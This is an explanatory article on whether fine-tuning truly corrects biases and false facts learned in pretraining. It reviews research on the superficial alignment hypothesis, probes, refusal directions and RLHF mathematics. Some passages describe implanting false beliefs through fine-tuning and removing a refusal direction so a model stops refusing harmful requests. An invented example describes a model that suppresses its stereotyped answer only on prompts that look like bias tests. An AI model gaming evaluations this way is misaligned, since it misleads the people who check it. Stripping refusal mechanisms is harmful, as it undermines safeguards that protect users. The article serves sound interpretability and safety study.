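# Can fine-tuning correct biases and factual errors learned in pretraining, or does it only change surface behaviour?

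## What would it mean for fine-tuning to correct a model, not just its answers?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of development, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Developers then fine-tune it by further training its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Post-training means all the fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into a released assistant.

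Web text contains many mistakes and prejudices, and a model trained to predict it learns both. Developers usually try to correct them afterwards by fine-tuning the model or adding instructions to the prompt, and the answers often improve. When fine-tuning improves the answers, it may have changed what the model learned in pretraining, or only what the model outputs in situations like those in the fine-tuning data. To tell which, we need to know something about how a model stores what it learns, and to decide what would count as a correction.

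### How pretraining stores facts and associations

For each token in the training text, the model assigns a probability to that token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible over the whole corpus:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Nothing in the formula refers to truth or fairness. A high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" lowers the loss because that is how the text continues. If most documents named another city, a high probability on that city would lower the loss instead. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in the data as a primary source of hallucination, the confident output of false statements.

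A small, controlled setting makes it easiest to see how a model stores facts from text in its weights. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies that each gave a person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned overall statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, while they formed the circuits used for recall. They learned who was born where only after this stall. According to earlier work that the paper draws on, an early layer combines the tokens of a name into one representation. The feed-forward layers then act like a database, with that representation as the key and the person's attributes as the values, and a late layer selects the attribute needed to complete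 the sentence. The researchers tested each model on sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so a good score meant that it had stored the fact and not just a string of words.

Models seem to learn stereotypes in the same way. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), using pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for the stereotyped version rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring general language ability. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the stereotyped pairing co-occurred more strongly in the training text than its alternative. This correlation was absent at the start and significant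 from step 2,000 onward. The researchers conjecture that a stereotype is simply a frequent co-occurrence pattern, which a model acquires through the same signal that teaches it language. Their evidence is correlational, but if they are right, a model has no separate store of prejudice that a developer could find and delete.

### What each kind of correction alters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises the process: people rank pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and further training maximises the learned reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This training maximises the average of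 r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how much their output distributions differ, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

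*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which post-training changes how a model presents a fact it had already learned. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

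All of these methods score only outputs. A model that has lost a false belief and a model that has learned to keep it out of its answers get the same loss or reward on the training examples, so the objective alone does not determine which one a developer gets.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to run any of these fine-tuning methods with fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. Such a small addition can still produce more than a superficial change. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the training that most often gave models false beliefs resembling genuine knowledge used LoRA. Prompting changes only the text on which the model conditions its next token, not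 the weights, so its effect ends when that text is gone.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge, so fine-tuning is not the detachable filter people sometimes imagine. It also argues that there is no neutral core to recover, because the pretrained model has already absorbed the norms and omissions of its data. Detachable filters do exist, but they sit outside the model.

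Pretraining is much larger than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a model with fully public training data, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. Token counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version. Even so, the imbalance gives some intuitive appeal to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that fine-tuning selects how they are expressed.

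### A wrong fact and a social bias are different targets

Correcting a factual error means getting the model to adopt the right answer. A social bias is an association, or a difference in how a model treats groups, so someone has to choose what should replace it. Equal treatment is often the correct choice, but not always. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that describes the law as identical for both is wrong.

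Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, sort bias tests by what could justify the expected answer. Descriptive tests cover facts about the world, such as which groups may claim a legal exemption. Normative tests cover what ought to happen, such as who should get a loan, so their expected answers rest on disputable values. Correlation tests, such as comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", don't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. Of 37 existing fairness benchmarks, they judged that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault, and more than half were correlation tests. A model can therefore improve on most of these benchmarks by ignoring group membership even where it matters.

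A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), states a principle in the prompt that either requires equal treatment regardless of group or warrants treatment that takes the group into account. The correct answer depends on which principle is stated. The paper also leaves out the descriptive questions, because a wrong answer there might come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to notice relevant differences. Facts and biases are hard to separate in practice. For example, a model should be able to report that most nurses are women, but it should not use that association to guess who "the nurse" is in a story.

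### Shallow and deep change: an invented example

A shallow change alters a model's outputs only in situations like those in the fine-tuning data and leaves the earlier association or belief in place. A deep change carries over to new situations, holds up when the model is challenged, and also appears in the model's internal representations. These are the patterns of activations (the numbers passed between layers) that encode a concept or statement while the model processes text.

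In an invented example, far simpler than any real model, a model chooses between a stereotyped and a neutral answer. Its log-odds for the stereotyped answer, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are 2.0, which is a probability of about 88%. Suppose the model should favour neither answer, which means log-odds of 0. One developer fine-tunes the model to subtract 2.0 whenever the prompt looks like a bias test, while another uses fine-tuning to set the association itself to zero.

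| | Prompt that looks like a bias test | Any other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 88% | 88% |
| Subtract 2.0 on bias tests only | 50% | 88% |
| Set the association to zero | 50% | 50% |

A benchmark made of obvious bias tests gives both corrected models a perfect score, but they behave very differently in use. If one prompt in a hundred looks like a bias test, the first model still gives the stereotyped answer to about 88% of all prompts.

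A hypothetical third model with log-odds of +2.0 on half the benchmark's items and −2.0 on the other half would average 50%, even though it is strongly biased on every item. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar pattern after translating English bias tests into seven languages and running them on ten open models. The average stereotype score fell in all 70 combinations of model and language, which looks like less bias, but scores on individual items stayed as far from neutral as before. They had mostly stopped following the English pattern. An item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 with the score for the same item reworded in English. Kumar compared languages, not models before and after fine-tuning, but an average that falls after fine-tuning could also hide bias that remains on individual items.

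### Four tests of depth

If a benchmark score cannot distinguish the two developers' models, we need other evidence. Slocum and colleagues propose three tests of "belief depth", their term for how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Their running example is a model fine-tuned to accept that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

The first test is whether the change carries over to new situations. The researchers ask the model for smart-oven code, or for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, and check whether the false temperature affects the result. The equivalent for a social bias is to check stories, references or summaries of job applications instead of test questions. The first developer's model in the example above fails this test immediately.

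A second test is whether the correction survives a challenge. Slocum and colleagues tell the model that someone has just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, or they have another model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that gives way to good evidence is behaving well, so the result counts against a correction only if the model returns to the old error under pressure alone.

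The third test is whether the model's internal representation has changed, which its behaviour may not reveal. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares kinds of fine-tuning that look similar in the model's behaviour. Training a model to play a character made it perform the role fluently but changed little of what it internally represents as true. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broad misbehaviour, changed those representations widely.

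The fourth test, which comes from a different line of work, is whether a correction survives further training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning in small synthetic settings typically adds a thin "wrapper" over intact capabilities, and that a few steps of later training on a related task restore the original behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason to test this separately, even for a correction that passes the other three tests. It reports that beliefs implanted by a method that does well on those three did not override the model's existing associations of comparable depth when training continued.

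How deeply fine-tuning corrects a model is a matter of degree, and a correction can pass one test of depth but fail another. Reporting which tests it passed is usually more informative than calling it deep.

### Looking inside a model

The third test requires tools for examining a model's activations. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to see whether it can read particular information from them. It computes ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are the learned weights and bias, and g turns the weighted sum into a prediction. A similar method subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. This gives a "truthfulness direction", and researchers can measure where a new statement falls along it.

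A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by recovering a linguistic property from the activations of models that could not use it for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that other methods must test. For example, a model needs some representation of gender to get pronouns right, so finding gender with a probe after debiasing does not by itself show that the model is still biased.

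Activation patching tests whether a particular activation inside a model helps cause its output. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) record a model's activations on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then run the false statement again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the true run. If the model's verdict moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location helps to produce the verdict. Researchers can also copy a base model's activations into its fine-tuned descendant to see whether they still have the same effect.

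In activation steering, researchers add a vector v to a model's activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. If steering along a supposed truthfulness direction makes the model accept false statements, the direction has some influence on which statements it accepts. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one task or model may not work on another, and that steering can disturb several features at once. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction influences the output, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

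## Where does the claim that fine-tuning is superficial come from, and what does it say?

The superficial alignment hypothesis got its name in 2023, when developers were fine-tuning chat models on instruction datasets of up to millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how few examples were enough. They trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers (about 750,000 tokens) using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

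Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with others on 300 new prompts and rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. It also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They tested only the corollary that a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

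The raters judged the quality of answers, and nobody tested whether fine-tuning had removed misconceptions from the base model. The safety results give some indication of how far such light training reaches. With 13 safety examples in the training set, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It gave unsafe responses more often when the intent was implicit, for example recommending an antihistamine when asked what to put in the food of a neighbour's barking dog.

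### Alignment by prompt alone

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put a 1,011-token prompt before each question to a base model, without changing its weights. The prompt contained general instructions and three sample answers. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B's safety score rose from 1.50 with a bare template to 4.96 with the prompt. Since the weights stayed the same, a model can get a near-perfect safety score without having unlearned anything.

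The same researchers measured how much fine-tuning changed which tokens a model chose. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer and checked, at every position, how the base model ranked the chosen token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However" and "cannot".

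These percentages are easy to over-interpret because, at every position, the base model was given the fine-tuned model's text up to that point. Once that text includes "cannot", the base model is very likely to continue with a refusal. A few shifted tokens can therefore determine a whole answer, and replacing a wrong date with the right one might also take only a token or two.

Prompting did less well in a later test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with the prompt, while the released GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Part of the original effect came from the settings used to pick tokens. With those settings, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with the prompt.

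### What more post-training adds

Judging models by their chat style can favour the one that reasons worse. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA chat examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The chat-trained model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, while the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it preferred the chat-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. Formatting mistakes largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

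Lambert, in his textbook on RLHF, accepts that the base model sets most of a finished model's potential. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, and post-training to the improvements that can make the car much faster over a season. OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. But he calls the hypothesis wrong, because base models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining its base model, and post-training compute has grown dramatically since. Lambert now expects the view that post-training only draws out existing abilities to hold mainly for lighter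 post-training.

Some of this dispute is about definitions. The original statement doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", or specify how good a model has to be for a small dataset to count as sufficient.

### The hypothesis restated in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replaces those words with a length. A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over that distribution. The complexity of the task at performance d is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches d:

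C(T, d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems on its own would have to handle English, plan the steps and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also use a trained model, whose weights θ don't count towards its length:

C(T, d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ d }

The information that the model holds about the task is the difference between the two:

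I(T, d; θ) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ)

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks of practical interest have a high C(T, d) but a low C(T, d | θ) when θ is a pretrained model.

No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, so the researchers built many working programs and used the length of the shortest one for each score as an upper bound. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, and others contain compressed training examples that they unpack and use to fine-tune the model. A program's length includes the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries, computing time or the effort of finding the program.

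The table gives some of the results for pretrained models. Besides GSM8K, it includes English-to-French translation, scored by overlap with a reference translation (BLEU), and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing only in lower case.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
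| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 5 million bits (0.6 MB) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | about 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its best |

The 151 KB program is smaller than the rank-16 adapter described earlier, which modifies a single weight matrix and takes about 262 KB at 16 bits per number. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text, by comparison, came to about 23.7 terabytes.

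Pretraining makes these scores reachable. Starting from random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. Post-training then lets much shorter programs reach them. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 KB, brought little further gain. This reduction in length is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the post-training data of both model families included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. The 6.2 GB figure is roughly the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the best score found came from retraining the whole model, and a much shorter program may be able to match it.

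This restatement accommodates the objections. Because the target score is now part of the claim, 1,000 examples may not teach a model all the maths it could learn, even if a few hundred bytes get it most of the way there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suspect that going much beyond 78.4% would take considerably more information. But the restated claim is hard to refute. They don't define how short the program or how high the score must be, and they can't measure I(T, d; θ), because nobody knows how long the shortest program without a model would be. The restatement seems more useful as a measuring scale than as a thesis about fine-tuning.

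### Does a short program make a shallow correction?

The number of kilobytes needed to adapt a model measures how much a developer has to specify. A small number doesn't mean that a correction made by fine-tuning is superficial, because a short specification can have wide effects. For example, a steering vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 KB, and adding it at every token can change everything the model writes. A table of a million corrected answers would take up many megabytes but affect only the answers it lists.

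In the earlier invented example, the deep correction is a shorter program than the superficial one. A program that corrects the model only on bias tests has to specify what a bias test looks like, while a program that sets the association to zero does not. Real models may have no single number that represents an association, in which case removing it could take far more bits than hiding it.

What we can learn about depth from the measure depends on which inputs T includes. If T also covers the new situations and challenges that separate deep from shallow changes, C(T, d | θ) measures how complex a correction must be to hold in all of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured maths, translation, instruction following and textual inference, so we can't infer from their low figures how complex a correction to a prejudice or a false belief must be.

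There is some evidence that kinds of correction differ. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its final output layer changes. This was enough to match fully aligned models on safety and on avoiding toxic text. A gap remained on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training the output layer alone is a poor way to find short programs, and that they see no reason to confine "superficial" to what a linear layer can read out. That is a fair complaint about the definition. The contrast still matters here, because it suggests that making a model less toxic can take a change at the very end of the network, while getting it to stop repeating misconceptions takes something more. (Ordinary SFT also alters the final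 layers most, as Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found by comparing models layer by layer.)

### Are the errors of pretraining fixed?

The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, and it doesn't imply that a model's mistakes are permanent. Web text often contains both a popular myth and its refutation, and a base model trained on it may give some probability to each. The hypothesis allows fine-tuning to select between them by moving probability from the myth to the refutation.

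Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper, work out how much selection can achieve. With the RLHF objective given earlier, the best possible trained model π satisfies, for any two answers a and b to the same prompt:

ln[π(a)/π(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Suppose the base model gives a myth 90% probability and the truth 10%. A reward advantage of about 4.4β for the truth would reverse those odds. If the truth started at one in a million, raising it to 90% would need an advantage of about 16β. In practice this would be even harder, because reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model samples, and ordinary sampling would almost never produce the true one.

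Li and Liu therefore distinguish the answers a model can practically produce, within a realistic budget for sampling and training, from those it can't. They call it elicitation when training makes the first kind more probable, and creation when training makes the second kind practical to produce. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either, depending on what information the training provides. But the equation describes only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the association behind the myth has changed.

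### Facts that were never in the pretraining data

The hypothesis predicts fairly clearly that a few examples of good answering style can't bring out a fact that was absent from pretraining and doesn't follow from anything the model learned. The examples may only teach the model to answer in the right format. In Li and Liu's terms, the correct answer starts with a probability near zero, so reweighting no longer describes the required change, and the training data must supply the fact. In terms of task complexity, the program must contain the fact.

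However, facts can take up very little space. Suppose 1,000 invented people were each born in one of 200 equally likely cities. Storing each birthplace takes at least log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so all 1,000 could fit in just under a kilobyte. At that rate, an efficient program of 151 KB could hold more than 100,000 such facts. Real fine-tuning is surely less efficient, but a small update doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

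Experimental evidence also contradicts the strict reading, which holds that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on direct questions about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, and its accuracy on those same questions rose from 8% to 65%. On questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist, accuracy rose only from 12% to 37%. A copy first trained on multi-step reasoning with older material reached 55% on these harder questions, so earlier post-training affected how well the model could use a new fact as well as how it phrased the answer.

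## What do supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning change inside a model?

If fine-tuning mostly selects from what a model learned in pretraining, a base model and its post-trained version should store facts in the same places and distinguish true statements from false ones in the same way. Du and colleagues tested this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each, they compared the base model with a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with the released assistant.

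### Where a model keeps its facts

The researchers mainly used causal tracing, which repeats the activation patching described earlier at every layer and token to build a map. Before each statement, the model read four examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured ln[P("TRUE")/P("FALSE")] after each copy. They averaged the results over many pairs of statements (238 pairs about cities for Llama), rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and set values below 0.5 to 0.

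In both base and post-trained models, the high values fell on the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the map for base Llama had correlations of about 0.98 to 0.998 with the maps for its two post-trained versions. The correlations for Mistral were similar, except on a set of negated Spanish translations, where the correlation for the SFT model was −0.08. That model strongly favoured "TRUE" for false statements and did so badly on the task that patching almost any activation seemed to work.

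Even with a correlation of 0.98, the maps differed by up to 0.5 at individual positions on the 0-to-1 scale, and replacing the low values with zeros probably makes them look more alike than they are. The statements were also easy. Du and colleagues took one of the seven sets from the SFT data to check that the result holds for material the fine-tuning covered, but a typical statement is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the base model almost certainly knew. The maps are therefore evidence about facts that a model keeps through post-training, and much weaker evidence about errors that post-training corrects.

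When the researchers copied activations from a base model into its post-trained descendant, the descendant nearly always used them correctly. Copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the base model's way of encoding facts and add new encodings that the base model often can't use.

### Truth stays put, refusal moves

The truthfulness direction barely changed. A probe built from base Llama classified the assistant's activations on statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe built from the assistant itself. The two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also flipped the assistant's verdicts about as well as adding its own direction did.

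Fine-tuning could correct a factual error without changing the model's truthfulness direction. The direction is like a scale from false to true, and a successful correction would move a statement from the false end to the true end. An unchanged direction therefore does not show that post-training leaves beliefs alone.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed it from the activations to test whether the model would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to test whether the model would start refusing harmless ones. The table shows how often the Llama assistant refused.

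| Direction used on the Llama assistant | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the assistant, so post-training must have created or moved much of the refusal mechanism. The base direction had more effect on the SFT model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. A developer who trains a model to decline loaded questions about a social group may therefore change its refusal mechanism without changing its representation of what is true about the group.

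### Finding a fact doesn't show where to change it

If such maps show where a model keeps an error, changing the weights there might correct it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They located each fact with a version of causal tracing that scrambles the subject's name instead of using a false statement. They then tried to overwrite the fact at different layers with ROME, a knowledge-editing method that makes a simple change to one feed-forward matrix.

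The tracing maps were of little use for predicting where edits would work best. At layer 6, the default for the ROME editing method, the correlation between how much information tracing found and how well edits worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 were highly successful on average, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers.

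An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the layers where it seems to be stored. So two models with nearly identical maps of fact storage may still give different answers, and developers can't use the maps to choose which layers to train. The success measure was the probability of the new answer to the edited prompt, which tests the model's output but not how deeply the edit changed the model.

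In ordinary SFT too, the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues compared base and SFT activations in OLMo 2 32B layer by layer and found the largest changes near the output. Similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and dropped to about 0.94 at the final layer. But when they trained OLMo 2 7B with LoRA adapters on only the middle layers, it solved 37.5% of the GSM8K maths problems, against 28% with adapters on every layer. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers hurt performance. Developers can also restrict training to certain components, such as the attention layers, and need to test that choice directly too.

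### Old abilities under a thin layer

The best-known mechanistic support for the idea that fine-tuning is superficial comes from two studies published in early 2024. In the first, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, researchers pretrained small models to count letters in a string and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a could get the right answer by adding one to that count, and models that had rarely counted b in pretraining did this.

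Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored these models' apparently lost ability to count a after fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights). A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the activations. When retrained to count a, the models reached full accuracy in about 3,000 steps, or 100 to 1,000 if they had counted b more often in pretraining. A comparison model that had never learned to count a took 4,500 steps.

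The researchers repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, then used several methods to train the twists away. The resulting models still put twists in between 12% and 69% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, they did so in between 44% and 88%, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The figures are noisy (one model went from 88% at step 30 to 50% at step 300), but the fine-tuned models generally relearned twists faster than the comparison model learned them.

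The second study followed a correction of the kind that developers actually make. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. They first looked for the source of the toxicity in the feed-forward layers, where each layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

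output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming activation, kᵢ is a "key" that determines when the vector vᵢ contributes to the output, and σ is a nonlinear function. Some of the vectors made insults and obscenities more likely when their keys matched the input. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

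DPO reduced the score further, to 0.208, but this was a shallow change in the terms used earlier. Lee and colleagues found that the model used the toxic vectors less, though the vectors themselves had hardly changed. Every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 would mean the same direction). Many small changes throughout the network had together shifted x away from the keys that trigger the toxic vectors, which lowered their mᵢ values. The researchers could then make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

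*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports the same kind of bypass in an experiment where fine-tuning restored a behaviour instead of suppressing it. The experimenters edited a model's weights to suppress its refusals, then fine-tuned it on general data in which an estimated 0.1% of the answers were explicit refusals. According to the paper, the refusals recovered even though the training didn't reverse the weight edit. The model reached the same output by another route, much as GPT-2 did after DPO. A developer therefore can't infer from restored behaviour that the original mechanism is back, or from an intact mechanism that the behaviour will return on its own.

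### When fine-tuning reaches further

These results may not generalise to every correction. Toxicity in GPT-2 is largely a matter of word choice and can be traced to specific vectors. A prejudice about who makes a good engineer may have no such vector, and alignment may affect a model's representation of race differently from its representation of swear words.

The letter-counting study also contains a partial counterexample. It fine-tuned models at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the pretraining average. In a related test, the researchers built a counting program directly into a model's weights and checked which letters the model attended to after fine-tuning. The model kept attending to the original letter at the lower rate, but its attention pattern changed at the higher rate when the data offered no shortcut. So fine-tuning can alter the model's computation when the updates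 are large enough and the old ability doesn't easily produce the right answer.

That condition seems important for corrections. If a model can fit the training data by detecting a bias test and suppressing its usual answer, the data contain this kind of shortcut. Examples varied enough to make the shortcut fail should make training more likely to alter the association, though the counting experiments are very different from correcting social bias.

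Du and colleagues' failed transfers from post-trained to base models are further evidence that post-training builds something new. However, none of these studies followed a particular circuit through a long fine-tuning run to see whether it was dismantled and replaced. The evidence for rebuilding is less direct than the evidence for bypassing, and it comes from fewer settings.

### How far a reward can move an answer

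With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), we can calculate how much change the objective calls for. For a single prompt, with π₀(y) as the starting probability of answer y, the objective given earlier is to maximise:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

To find the best π, define a new distribution that multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of its reward, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1:

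π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms containing π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), which gives the earlier equation for the odds of two answers. DPO relies on the same relation. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels β ln Z, so a developer can train on pairs of answers without computing Z.

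Suppose a model gives a neutral answer with probability 0.30 and a stereotyped one with probability 0.70. The neutral answer earns a reward of 1, the stereotyped one earns 0, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.5. The neutral answer's weight becomes 0.30 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the stereotyped answer's stays at 0.70, so the new probability of the neutral answer is 2.22/2.92, or about 0.76. Even perfect training would leave the stereotyped answer at 24%, because removing it entirely would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward.

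The same calculation for a correct answer that starts out rare gives very different results:

| Starting probability of the rewarded answer | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000007 | 0.02 |

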